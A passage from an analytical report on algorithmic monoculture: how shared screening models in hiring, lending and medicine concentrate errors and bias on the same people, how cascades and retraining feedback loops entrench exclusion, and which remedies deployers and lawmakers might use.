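- Firm 1 ranks B first (two rankings) and Firm 2 ranks A above C (three rankings), which makes six more.

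C goes unhired in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is again one third. Both firms rank C last in only four of those 12 pairs, and in two of the 12 neither firm does. For example, if Firm 1's order is A, C, B and Firm 2's is B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, and C is not hired despite being both firms' second choice.

In a larger market, the number of people hired stays the same only if employers adjust their cut-offs. Peng and Garg proved that employers sharing a model need a lower cut-off to fill every job. Suppose three employers have jobs for half of all applicants and score them at random. If they score applicants independently, each needs to make offers to only 20.6% of them, because 1 − 0.794³ = 50% of applicants then get at least one offer. If they share one set of scores, they must make offers to the top 50%. Employers that adopted a shared model but still made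 offers to only the top 20.6% would leave more than half of their jobs empty.

If sharing a model shut more people out of work, more vacancies would go unfilled, and employers that needed staff would have good reason to lower their cut-offs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that some searches may fail when firms all pursue the same candidates, but they see no reason to expect much more unemployment. Their argument is convincing as far as the total number of people without work is concerned.

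A critic could instead object that a shared model keeps the same people out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate models can do this too. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B again gets no job. This example shows only that repeated exclusion is possible with separate models. Their stronger point is that several models may together be more accurate than one, and an accurate system tends to give the same answers each year unless people change. But the reason someone stays out of work matters, because an accurate system would keep rejecting the weakest candidates, while a single model might keep misjudging a strong one.

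Another version of the objection is about fair chances. The philosopher John Broome argues that when people have unequal claims to something, each should get a chance in proportion to their claim. One fixed model seems to give each applicant a chance of either 0% or 100%, while separate models give most people a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this for jobs, where some candidates are better qualified than others. Even if it does, an in-between chance is not always fairer. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin.

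### Where places are not fixed

The reply is weaker where refusing one person does not open a place for someone else. Suppose two hospitals each miss 10% of cancers. If they miss them independently, 1% of patients with cancer who go to both will get the wrong answer twice. If both hospitals run the same model on the same scan, 10% will. No other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Public benefits can work the same way. If an office pays everyone who is eligible, wrongly refusing one person does not help another applicant.

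Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work but extend their reply to university places and lending. University places are limited in much the same way as jobs, but it is less clear that loans are. They reason that lenders have limited money to lend and that borrowers can take on only so much debt. But a bank that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above a fixed limit may lend less when fewer people pass. If all banks adopt the same risk model and keep their limits, more people could be refused by every bank.

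Hiring can also involve fixed cut-offs at the screening stage, as it did at pymetrics. Hedden and Raghavan instead consider firms that use a shared algorithm to rank all applicants and then hire from the top, so the runner-up at one firm may get the job at the next. They chose this as the most extreme form of sharing, and reasoned that if it is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that applicants are excluded from a job if no human considers their application, because they then have no chance of getting it. She thinks people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the screening system if a cheap alternative would reduce this exclusion instead of moving it to others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting through a screen is usually worth little without a job at the end. They also say that screened-out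 applicants did have a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season began. But they concede that an interview can give applicants practice and confidence.

Their inference from full ranking to screening is doubtful for another reason. A recruiter may notice a strength that the model missed. If firms use different screens, a candidate whom one model underrates will probably still reach a recruiter somewhere, who can correct the mistake. If firms share a screen, no recruiter sees the application. Full ranking by algorithm leaves out recruiters, so comparing shared and separate rankings cannot measure the loss of these corrections. The number of jobs is the same, but more of the people without one may have been rejected because of a mistake that nobody had the chance to correct.

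### When every model is tilted the same way

Sharing a model might also make it more likely that a whole group misses out. Hedden and Raghavan show that this depends on what we know about the models. If we know nothing, any ten of the 100 applicants are equally likely to be the ten without jobs, so a group of ten faces the same risk with one model or many. If we know that every model puts some group at the very bottom, but not which group, a shared model is certain to shut out a group, while separate models might not. If we know that no model does this, a shared model cannot shut out a whole group, but separate models could in an unlucky combination. They think none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others.

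Historical data can produce a fourth situation, in which all the available models disfavour the same group. Separate models then protect that group less than critics of monoculture might hope, and can even widen the gap between groups. In an invented example, four employers have jobs for half of all applicants. The applicants form two groups of equal size and ability. Each model gives every applicant a random score between 0 and 10, then subtracts 2 points from members of the group it disfavours.

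| How the four employers score applicants | First group hired | Second group hired |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model that penalises the second group | 60% | 40% |
| Four separate models that all penalise the second group | 73% | 27% |
| Four separate models, two penalising each group | 50% | 50% |

With the shared model, the cut-off that fills the jobs is 4. People in the first group pass 60% of the time, and people in the second need 6 points before the penalty, so they pass 40% of the time. With separate models, a person gets a job if the best of their four scores passes, so the cut-off rises to about 7.23. The chance of passing with at least one employer is 1 − 0.723⁴ = 73% for the first group and 1 − 0.923⁴ = 27% for the second. Taking the best of four scores removes much of the effect of luck, but the penalty lowers all four scores. With a very large number of such employers, nearly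 every job would go to the first group.

Different models therefore protect a group only to the extent that their biases differ. Language models' biases seem to differ on race in some tasks, but much less on age. Real models also make some of the same mistakes about individuals, which would bring the second row of the table closer to the first. The result also depends on the kind of error. Peng and Garg (2024) proved in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that if huge errors are common enough, independent rankings in a large market amount to choosing people at random. Both the penalty in the example and people's ability would then have almost no effect on who is chosen.

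Developers could build models that disagree more. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers about the same person. But it adds that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it. This variety may help an applicant whom one model happens to misjudge, but it would not remove a penalty that comes from the labels used to train all the models.

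Hedden and Raghavan point out that sharing a model may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because everyone's results come directly from one ranking. With separate models, who gets a job also depends on how the rankings interact and the order in which firms hire, so a group could do badly without any single model being clearly at fault.

### Why better advice can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that even when each firm gains from using a more accurate shared algorithm, the firms together can hire worse people than they would without it.

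In an invented example, two firms each have one job to fill, and chance decides which hires first. There are three candidates, one strong and two weak. Each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The recruiters make their mistakes independently. A vendor offers both firms a more accurate algorithm, which ranks the strong candidate first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%.

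| What the firms use | Firm X hires the strong candidate | Firm Y hires the strong candidate | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiter | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| X uses the algorithm, Y its recruiter | 47.5% | 42.25% | 89.75% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

If both firms rely on recruiters, the one that hires first gets the strong candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm has a 70% chance of hiring that candidate, because its recruiter may have ranked them first, or second but above the one weak candidate who is left. One of the two firms therefore hires the strong candidate 88% of the time (60% + 40% × 70%). If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so they both miss the strong candidate whenever the list ranks that person last.

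Firms X and Y each do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

They proved that, under two conditions, however accurate the firms' own recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose but that leaves them worse off together. The first condition is that a firm does better when its competitor is less accurate. The second is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. This means that a committee that has just hired the top person on its list would, on average, make a better second hire by meeting again and drawing up a new list than by taking the second person on the old one.

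The effect can be tiny. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's calculations, with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of the people hired was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the firms lost about 4%. The conditions also don't hold in some standard models of ranking, such as the Plackett–Luce model, where a fresh ranking is no better for the second firm than an equally accurate one that its competitor has already used.

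### Large markets

The loss can be much greater with many employers. In the market that Peng and Garg studied, every applicant has a true value *v*, and an employer sees only a score, which is *v* plus a random error. If employers share a model, an applicant's error is the same at all of them; otherwise, each employer makes its own error. An applicant finds a job if their best score is above the cut-off.

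Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but a single assessment has a 25% chance of putting Bob ahead. If all employers share that assessment, the chance of a mistake stays at 25% however many employers there are. If each employer makes its own assessment, Alice and Bob each compete with their best score, and the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's falls towards zero as the number of employers grows. In the limit, employers with separate assessments hire only the best candidates, even if each judges much less accurately than the shared model would. This holds when extreme errors are rare, such as when errors follow a bell curve.

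The same mechanism widened the gap between the two groups in the example with four employers. An applicant's best score out of many reflects whatever the scores have in common. If that is ability, employers hire better people, but if it is prejudice, they exclude a group more thoroughly. Peng and Garg say their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias.

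Applicants who find work do better under a shared model, as in the simulated labour market. In Peng and Garg's market, they all get their first choice of employer. A fairly strong candidate may therefore have to choose between a better chance of the ideal job under a shared model and a better chance of any job under separate ones.

People who apply widely also do better under separate models, as they did in the simulation, and they may already be better off. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a form that many US colleges accept, in which students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. The gain in accuracy also shrinks if applicants differ a lot in how many applications they send, because colleges or employers with separate models may then take a weaker candidate who applied everywhere over a stronger one who did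 not.

The gain also depends on employers making independent mistakes, which Hedden and Raghavan think is implausible for people as well as models. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The more their mistakes coincide, the less employers gain from having separate models.

### Limits on the loss

In Peng and Garg's comparison, employers have no choice about sharing a model. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) asked how much value can be lost when each firm chooses for itself. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who worked with Raghavan.) They allowed any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. They proved that when no firm wants to change its choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible combination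 of choices would give. The price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the total the firms reach on their own, is therefore at most 2.

The proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best combination. Under the firms' actual choices, each of these people has either been hired by an earlier firm or is still available when the firm that would hire them under the best combination takes its turn. One of these two groups must account for at least half of the total value. If it is the people already hired, their value isn't lost, because other firms have it. If it is the people still available, each firm could have switched to the ranking it uses in the best combination and done at least as well as hiring its candidate from this group. No firm wants to switch, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

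A guarantee of half is weak, although Kleinberg and colleagues describe the outcome as close to optimal. They constructed cases where the loss is very close to half, so no better general guarantee is possible. Typical losses may be much smaller. In the example with two firms and three candidates, the firms' actual choices find the strong candidate 85% of the time, compared with 89.75% for the best combination, a loss of about 5%.

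The guarantee also assumes that every ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A prejudiced ranking can break this rule, for example by usually placing a slightly better older candidate below a younger one. If the right order is always at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes

price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²

With δ = 0, this gives 2 again. With δ = 0.2, it gives about 2.6, so the firms are guaranteed only 39% of the best possible total. If there is no limit on how wrong the rankings can be, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Inherited bias weakens the main reassurance about employers' losses. The bound also covers only the total value of the people hired, not whether the people left out come from one group.

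Hedden and Raghavan go further and argue that a shared model need not cause any loss. Every firm could use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines all the separate ones. They simulated markets of 1,000 candidates in which each firm's estimate of a candidate's ability had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble, which averaged all the firms' estimates, hired the best people. Separate models were a close second, and an ordinary shared model was further behind. With ten firms, for example, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16.

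So the loss comes from discarding independent information, and a shared model that keeps this information avoids it. The result is sound in theory, but someone has to collect the separate estimates first. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical, because a vendor that had to consult every firm's hiring managers would lose much of the reason for building an algorithm. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share. If ten models each score the same group 2 points too low, so does their average. Because the average has less random error, that penalty can decide more cases.

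### Candidates nobody has tried

Employers learn how good a certain kind of candidate is partly by hiring some. A model that always picks whoever looks best on current evidence may never correct an early mistake about a kind of candidate that employers have rarely hired. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

Suppose 70% of applicants from a certain kind of college would do well in a job, but an employer stops hiring them if the first two fail. If ten employers share a model trained on the same two hires, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that all ten stop. If each employer learns only from its own first two hires, about one of the ten will stop on average, but it is almost impossible that all ten will. Applicants from these colleges can then still find work, and the employers that hire them continue to produce evidence of how well such applicants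 do.

Hedden and Raghavan studied this with bandit problems, a standard way to model choices between options whose value is uncertain. In the simplest version, people repeatedly choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. Either everyone sees all the results, or separate groups each see only their own. They proved that, over a long enough time, society more often fails to learn which option is better when everyone shares the same information.

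Hiring differs because two firms cannot hire the same person. Even if all firms agree on who is best, most have to hire someone further down the list, so together they try out more people than they otherwise would. To test whether this makes up for sharing a model, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Each firm began with five observations of every candidate, which were the same for all firms under monoculture (a shared model) and different for each firm under polyculture (separate models). Separate models still did better for every number of firms tested, both in the performance of the people hired and in how well the results identified the best candidates.

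A combined model that started with all the firms' observations produced much better hires than the separate models and was about as good at identifying the best candidates. A shared model can also explore deliberately, as the experimental résumé screener at a Fortune 500 firm did. Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms such as LinkedIn and Netflix already experiment with what they show. However, the employer that selects an unfamiliar candidate bears the risk, while every other user of the model benefits from what the model learns. A vendor whose clients want the best candidate today may therefore find it hard to sell them a model that explores.

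The hiring simulation also assumed that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform. Real employers rarely disclose this, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. A firm that hires someone the shared model underrates may discover the mistake, but unless its results reach the vendor, the model will keep giving similar applicants low scores at the other firms that use it.

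## How one biased decision feeds into later ones

A refusal can appear on a person's record and can also change the data that later models learn from. Either way, one organisation's mistake can affect decisions at others, even those that use a different model.

### Common cause and cascade

Two systems may fail the same person because of a common cause, which is a fault they share, such as the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found in models from different developers. In a cascade, one system's error becomes an input to a later decision, and the later system may have no fault of its own. If the first decision were reversed, the second system would still refuse the person where there was a common cause, but would accept them in a pure cascade.

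The same person can be harmed both by a bias that several models share and by the effects of an earlier rejection. Suppose Nadia, who is 52, applies for a job and is rejected because the employer's screening model marks her down for her age. She spends the next eight months out of work. A second employer uses another vendor's model, which has the same age penalty and also rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than six months. Such a rule was common among employers in the *Hidden Workers* survey that screened by software. Nadia then applies for a loan to retrain, and the lender refuses because its model gives her a poor score for having no recent income. That model may be accurate, since people without an income probably do default more often. An audit of the lender could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the refusal follows from a mistake by an employer the lender has never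 dealt with.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and, six months later, for a loan. The employer refuses 40% of them, and the lender would also refuse 40% if nothing linked the two decisions. With a common cause, the lender refuses 60% of the people the employer refused and fewer of the others, so its overall refusal rate stays at 40%. In the cascade, being out of work raises a person's chance of being refused the loan by 20 percentage points.

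| Link between the two decisions | Refused the loan | Refused both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 160 |
| Common cause | 400 | 240 |
| Cascade | 480 | 240 |
| Common cause and cascade | 480 | 320 |

The common cause concentrates refusals on the same people, while the cascade does this and also adds 80 refusals. The homogenisation ratio can hide these extra refusals. Although 240 people get two refusals in each case, the ratio is 1.5 for the common cause and only 1.25 for the cascade, because the cascade raises the lender's refusal rate and therefore the baseline. Giving the lender a different model would remove the shared fault but not the 80 extra refusals.

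People can also fall behind without their own score getting worse. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a model of lending in which a borrower's score rises after a repayment, falls after a default and stays the same after a refusal. If a lender requires a score of 595, and two people who would both repay have scores of 600 and 590, only the first gets a loan. If each repaid loan adds 10 points, after five loans their scores are 650 and 590. In the general version of the model, a refusal can also lower the score, which is closer to Nadia's case. The paper assumes these score changes and does not measure them.

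### Retraining on the people accepted

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so retraining corrects some mistakes and preserves others. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from any town where it expects more than 10% of borrowers to default. In one town it expects 12% when the true rate is 5%, and in another it expects 5% when the true rate is 12%. It lends in the second town, sees the defaults, raises its estimate and stops lending there. It makes no loans in the first, so its estimate there stays at 12% however often it retrains, and it keeps wrongly refusing people from that town.

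*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a formal example. A model scores each applicant as *θx* and accepts those who score zero or more. If *θ* is positive, it accepts only applicants with *x* = 1, all of whom turn out well. The new training data then cover only these applicants and cannot show how the rejected ones would have done. Lenders with different models might accept some of the rejected applicants and record their outcomes, but lenders that share a model and a cut-off all reject the same applicants.

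How much of the missing information can be recovered depends on the field. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if the person is accepted. An untested patient either has cancer or does not, and later symptoms may reveal it, whereas a loan that was never made has no repayment record. The lender can still compare acceptance rates across groups without knowing outcomes, but this does not show which refusals were mistakes.

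People may also stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop and gives the example of non-native speakers who give up on a product. A group can eventually disappear from the candidate pool, and later training data will contain even fewer of its members.

The case that retraining makes exclusion last rests here on theory and not on the records of a lender that retrained its model.

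### Training on text that models wrote

Some developers of hiring tools already train on generated data. Whether this amplifies a bias depends partly on how the model that generated the data chooses its words. Suppose 70% of the nurses in that model's training texts are women. If it writes "she" for 70% of nurses, it passes on the same proportion, but if it always picks the more likely word, it writes "she" every time, and the next model learns that all nurses are women. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto found that the amount of amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

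Rare groups can disappear from a model's output even when the model copies proportions faithfully. If one text in 100 mentions a small community, and the model generates 100 new texts at the same rate, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions it. A model trained only on texts that omit the community cannot learn about it. This loss is much slower with larger datasets. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* describes how indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects and puts the rarer parts of the original data at risk. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that minority groups can lose representation in this way even if the first dataset was unbiased.

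Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows too. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then used the model to generate biographies as training data for the next round, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they tested the model on real biographies, where it had to pick each person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. The gap score in the table is higher when the model picks the right profession more often for one sex than for the other.

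| Training each round | How the model wrote the biographies | After human text only | Round 1 | Highest | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from the last round's model | Completed human-written openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued from the last round's model | Imitated three human examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Started again from the base model | Completed human-written openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
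| Started again from the base model | Imitated three human examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in the first round under all four arrangements, while scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who watched only general performance would have missed the change. The model became better at recognising female nurses relative to male nurses, and male professors relative to female professors, so training had strengthened existing associations.

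The growth was less steady than the paper's summary suggests. In the second row, the gap fell almost back to where it started. By then the model's accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its general knowledge score was about what guessing would produce, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the model had improved. On a separate test of bias towards stereotyped sentences, scores after five rounds were higher than at the start under two arrangements and lower under the other two.

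The test was also severe, because the training data after the first stage contained no complete human-written biographies. Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general decline. They tested only one small model, and only for gender bias.

### People who follow a biased recommendation

Many employers have a person review a model's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Reviewers could stop a cascade by correcting the model's errors, or continue it by accepting them.

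The researchers asked 528 people online to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Each task had two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic ones, all about equally qualified, plus a fifth who clearly lacked the qualifications. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The analysis left out tasks where someone chose the unqualified candidate, so in every remaining task the participant chose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

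For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. When a simulated AI favoured White candidates in about 74% of cases, participants favoured them in 75%. Participants chose White candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

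These figures probably overstate how far a recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. The candidates were equally good and participants had to favour one group, so following the AI settled a tie without making them pass over a better candidate. A recruiter might resist if the model preferred someone plainly weaker. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias. There is some evidence from real use, though, where doctors who could overrule the health-cost algorithm did little to correct its racial gap.

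If recruiters usually follow a shared model's recommendations, human review does little to make employers' decisions independent of each other. Suppose a model wrongly recommends rejecting someone at five employers, and each recruiter independently overrules it 10% of the time. The person still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being rejected by all five. The employers will also record these rejections as human decisions, and a developer who later trains a model on those records may take them as evidence that the recruiters agreed with the recommendations.

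### Agents that check each other's work

An organisation may instead use one AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps) to check the work of another. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that agents built on the same or similar foundation models can share blind spots, so their agreement can look like confirmation when they are all wrong.

A small calculation shows what agreement is worth. Suppose each of two agents gives the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions.

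| How the second agent's errors relate to the first's | Both wrong | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1.2% |
| Wrong on 60% of the first agent's errors | 6% | 6.5% |
| Always the same | 10% | 10% |

If the errors always coincide, the second agent's approval provides no information. In the middle case, the second agent still catches four errors in ten, but an organisation that assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

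If the checker sees only the original application, any error it shares with the first agent has a common cause. If it also reads the first agent's reasoning, errors can cascade, because a persuasive but mistaken argument may lead the checker to an error it would not have made alone. Gradient Institute also points to self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own style of reasoning more favourably. Gradient Institute's main empirical support is a finding by Kim and colleagues that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. The models in that study answered separately, so the finding is evidence for a common cause but not for a cascade.

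### Forty rounds of hiring without a biased history

A cascade can also begin by chance. Wu and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, had language models play a game in which they filled jobs in a fictional city, aiming to make as many successful hires as possible. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled one job from four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It was told immediately whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the models were not told this.

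The jobs fell into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors and janitors, for example, were in different types. The researchers measured how strongly each group ended up in particular types:

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job distributions

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread across the four types, from 0 if the group gets only one type to 2 if its jobs divide evenly. The index is therefore 0 if every group has an even spread and 2 if each group does a single type of job.

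| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants in an earlier study | 0.84 |
| Newest models tested, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors did, although newer models tend to do better on standard bias tests.

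The likely mechanism is too little exploration. If the first Tufa hired as a doctor succeeds, as happens nine times out of ten, the model tends to choose a Tufa for the next such job and gets no evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. When the groups are equal, this does not lower the model's success rate, because any choice succeeds 90% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried a version in which each group was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. After 40 rounds, two models had to name the best group for each type of job. They were right 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and increasing the number of rounds to 80 did not help.

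The jobs each group got usually varied from run to run, so prior associations with the invented names cannot explain most of the sorting. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, its assignments were much more consistent, so something about the names or the set-up may have influenced it.

Employers that each trained such a model on their own results would therefore tend to develop different biases. If a vendor instead retrained one model on their pooled results, a single run of luck could give them all the same bias.

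Real applications contain much more than a group label. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education brought most models' sorting by group close to the level expected from random assignment, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape helped less. Lower success rates also reduced the sorting, presumably because the models tried other groups after failures. Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. Making diversity part of the stated goal worked best, and almost all the models then sorted less than random assignment would. But if groups did differ in their chances of success, that goal could reduce the number of successful hires.

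### A freight market where favourites fill up

How long an imbalance lasts also depends on what happens to those who are chosen. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 companies with goods to send used language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to choose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. Each company's model was given the firms' prices, customer ratings and size, and ranked its top three. The load went to the highest-ranked firm with room left that day.

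Choices affected later choices in two ways. Trucking firms earned ratings only by carrying loads, so a firm that nobody chose could not build a reputation. Popular firms, however, filled up and raised their prices:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (tons requested ÷ daily capacity − 1)]

A firm that received requests for three times its capacity therefore charged 20% more the next day, up to a fixed limit.

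With OpenAI's model, the three most popular firms received an average of 79% of first choices on the first day because the models had similar preferences, not because the other firms had done anything wrong. By the end of the month, the top three's share of recent choices had fallen to 42%, still above the 18% expected if the models had chosen at random. In one run, the first day's favourite fell from 74% of first choices to about 12%.

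Newcomers benefited from the overflow. One firm with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished at 0.84. Human labour markets can be harder for newcomers. Ezaki and colleagues cite field research by Pallais (2014) in which workers without a track record could not get work.

The researchers then made prices react at a fifth of the usual speed. The favourite lost business more slowly but ended with about the same share, so the limit on capacity caused most of the loss and prices mainly affected how quickly it happened. The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the companies' gain per load.

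The result also varied widely across repeated simulations. The top three firms' final share ranged from about 31% to 69%, and in one of the most concentrated cases four firms received no first choices in the last week. Dividing the companies among the three vendors' models had no clear effect, but showing how much capacity each firm had left cut the top three's share from 46% to 29%.

The 50 companies' prompts differed only in their stated priorities, so the first-day rush is close to a worst case. A firm's reliability affected only its reviews, not whether a delivery failed.

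The same kind of correction could happen in hiring, where employers also run out of favoured candidates, but not at a lender that approves everyone above a fixed cut-off. Nadia could therefore find work once employers run out of first choices, but still be unable to get a loan.

### Which cascades have appeared in real use

Most of the evidence from real use concerns a single link in a chain of decisions. None of the studies described here follows real people from a model's mistaken refusal to the decisions that came after it.

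| Cascade | Evidence from real use | Evidence only from experiments, simulations or theory |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal damages a later application | Employers report filtering out people with employment gaps | How often a model's mistake starts such a chain |
| Retraining on accepted people | Institutions lack outcomes for those they refuse | Retraining makes the exclusion last |
| Training on generated data | Hiring-tool developers use such data | Gender gaps widen and rare groups disappear |
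| People follow a biased model | Doctors barely corrected the health-cost algorithm | Reviewers copy a model's racial preferences |
| Agents confirm each other's errors | None described here | Shared errors make agreement less informative |
| Chance results become a group bias | None described here for language models | Models sort equal groups into different jobs |
| Shared preferences shape a market | None described here for language models | Capacity limits and prices partly undo the imbalance |

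## What deployers, auditors and lawmakers can do

A remedy can keep a model from learning to repeat past exclusions, keep one model's mistakes from reaching every deployer, or give people another chance after a refusal. Few remedies do more than one of these. A change that makes every model fairer can leave the remaining failures just as concentrated on the same people.

### Correcting the label

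The most direct way to remove an inherited bias is to change the label, meaning the outcome the model learns to predict. The best evidence comes from the US health-cost algorithm, under which Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a label that combined cost with health removed most of that gap. Sharing a model helps here, because one vendor can correct the label for all its clients at once, whereas hospitals with separate cost-based models would each need their own correction.

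The main difficulty is finding a better label. Hospitals record illness as well as spending, but an employer has no performance reviews for the people it rejected, and its reviews of the people it hired may be prejudiced too. A developer that cannot replace the label can use features that reveal less about group membership. By Isley and colleagues' formula, if the features revealed gender a third as well, they would pass on a third as much of the bias added to the labels.

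Even with a corrected label, though, the model's remaining mistakes fall on the same people, because every employer that uses it refuses them.

### Choosing a different model

Changing vendor can stop an error from spreading, but only if the new model fails different people. A deployer can check this before it buys by running the candidate models on the same past applications. Suppose its competitors use model A, which refuses 400 of 1,000 people, and that models B and C would also refuse 400 each. If B refuses 380 of the people A refuses and C refuses 240 of them, C gives 160 of A's rejects another chance and B gives only 20. (Independent refusals would overlap on 160 people, so even C's mistakes may partly coincide with A's.)

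Few employers have a reason to run this test, since most of the benefit goes to applicants, and employers may not know which models their competitors use. Lawmakers could try to require more variety. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman suggested banning any one company or its algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. But six vendors could satisfy such a law while building on the same foundation model. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues warn that the usual measures of market concentration are a poor guide to systemic rejection, because one company's models can differ widely from each other, while rival companies' models can reject the same people.

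A single firm's fairness efforts can also have unexpected effects on the market. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites Gradwohl and colleagues, who found that making one competitor's model fairer could make outcomes across the market less fair, and Dai and colleagues, who found that if only some employers adopt fairness policies, applicants may respond in ways that segregate the workforce between employers.

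### Lotteries near the cut-off

In the manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its decisions. Firms could do this by holding a lottery among people close to the cut-off, where a small difference in score is a weak reason to accept one person and refuse another.

Suppose five employers share a model and each refuses the lower-scoring half of the same 1,000 applicants, so 500 people get five refusals. Suppose instead that each employer accepts the top 400, refuses the bottom 400 and gives each of the middle 200 a 50% chance. If the employers make separate random draws, about six of the middle 200 get five refusals (200 × 0.5⁵), and the total falls to about 406. If the vendor makes one draw and sends every employer the result, the total stays at about 500.

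Employers lose little by using the lottery if scores near the cut-off barely predict performance. But it does not help the bottom 400, who may include a strong candidate whose score the model lowered sharply because of age or dialect. If the number of jobs is fixed, the lottery changes who is out of work but does not reduce unemployment. The argument for it is philosophical and is not based on a trial with real employers.

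Lenders could use a small lottery to correct mistakes that retraining would preserve. The lender in the earlier example, which expected 12% of a town's borrowers to default when the true rate was 5%, could make 200 loans there to randomly chosen applicants. It would see about 10 defaults instead of the 24 it expected, which would be strong evidence that its estimate was too high. If the estimate was right, the test would cost the lender the losses from about 24 defaults.

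### Combining assessments

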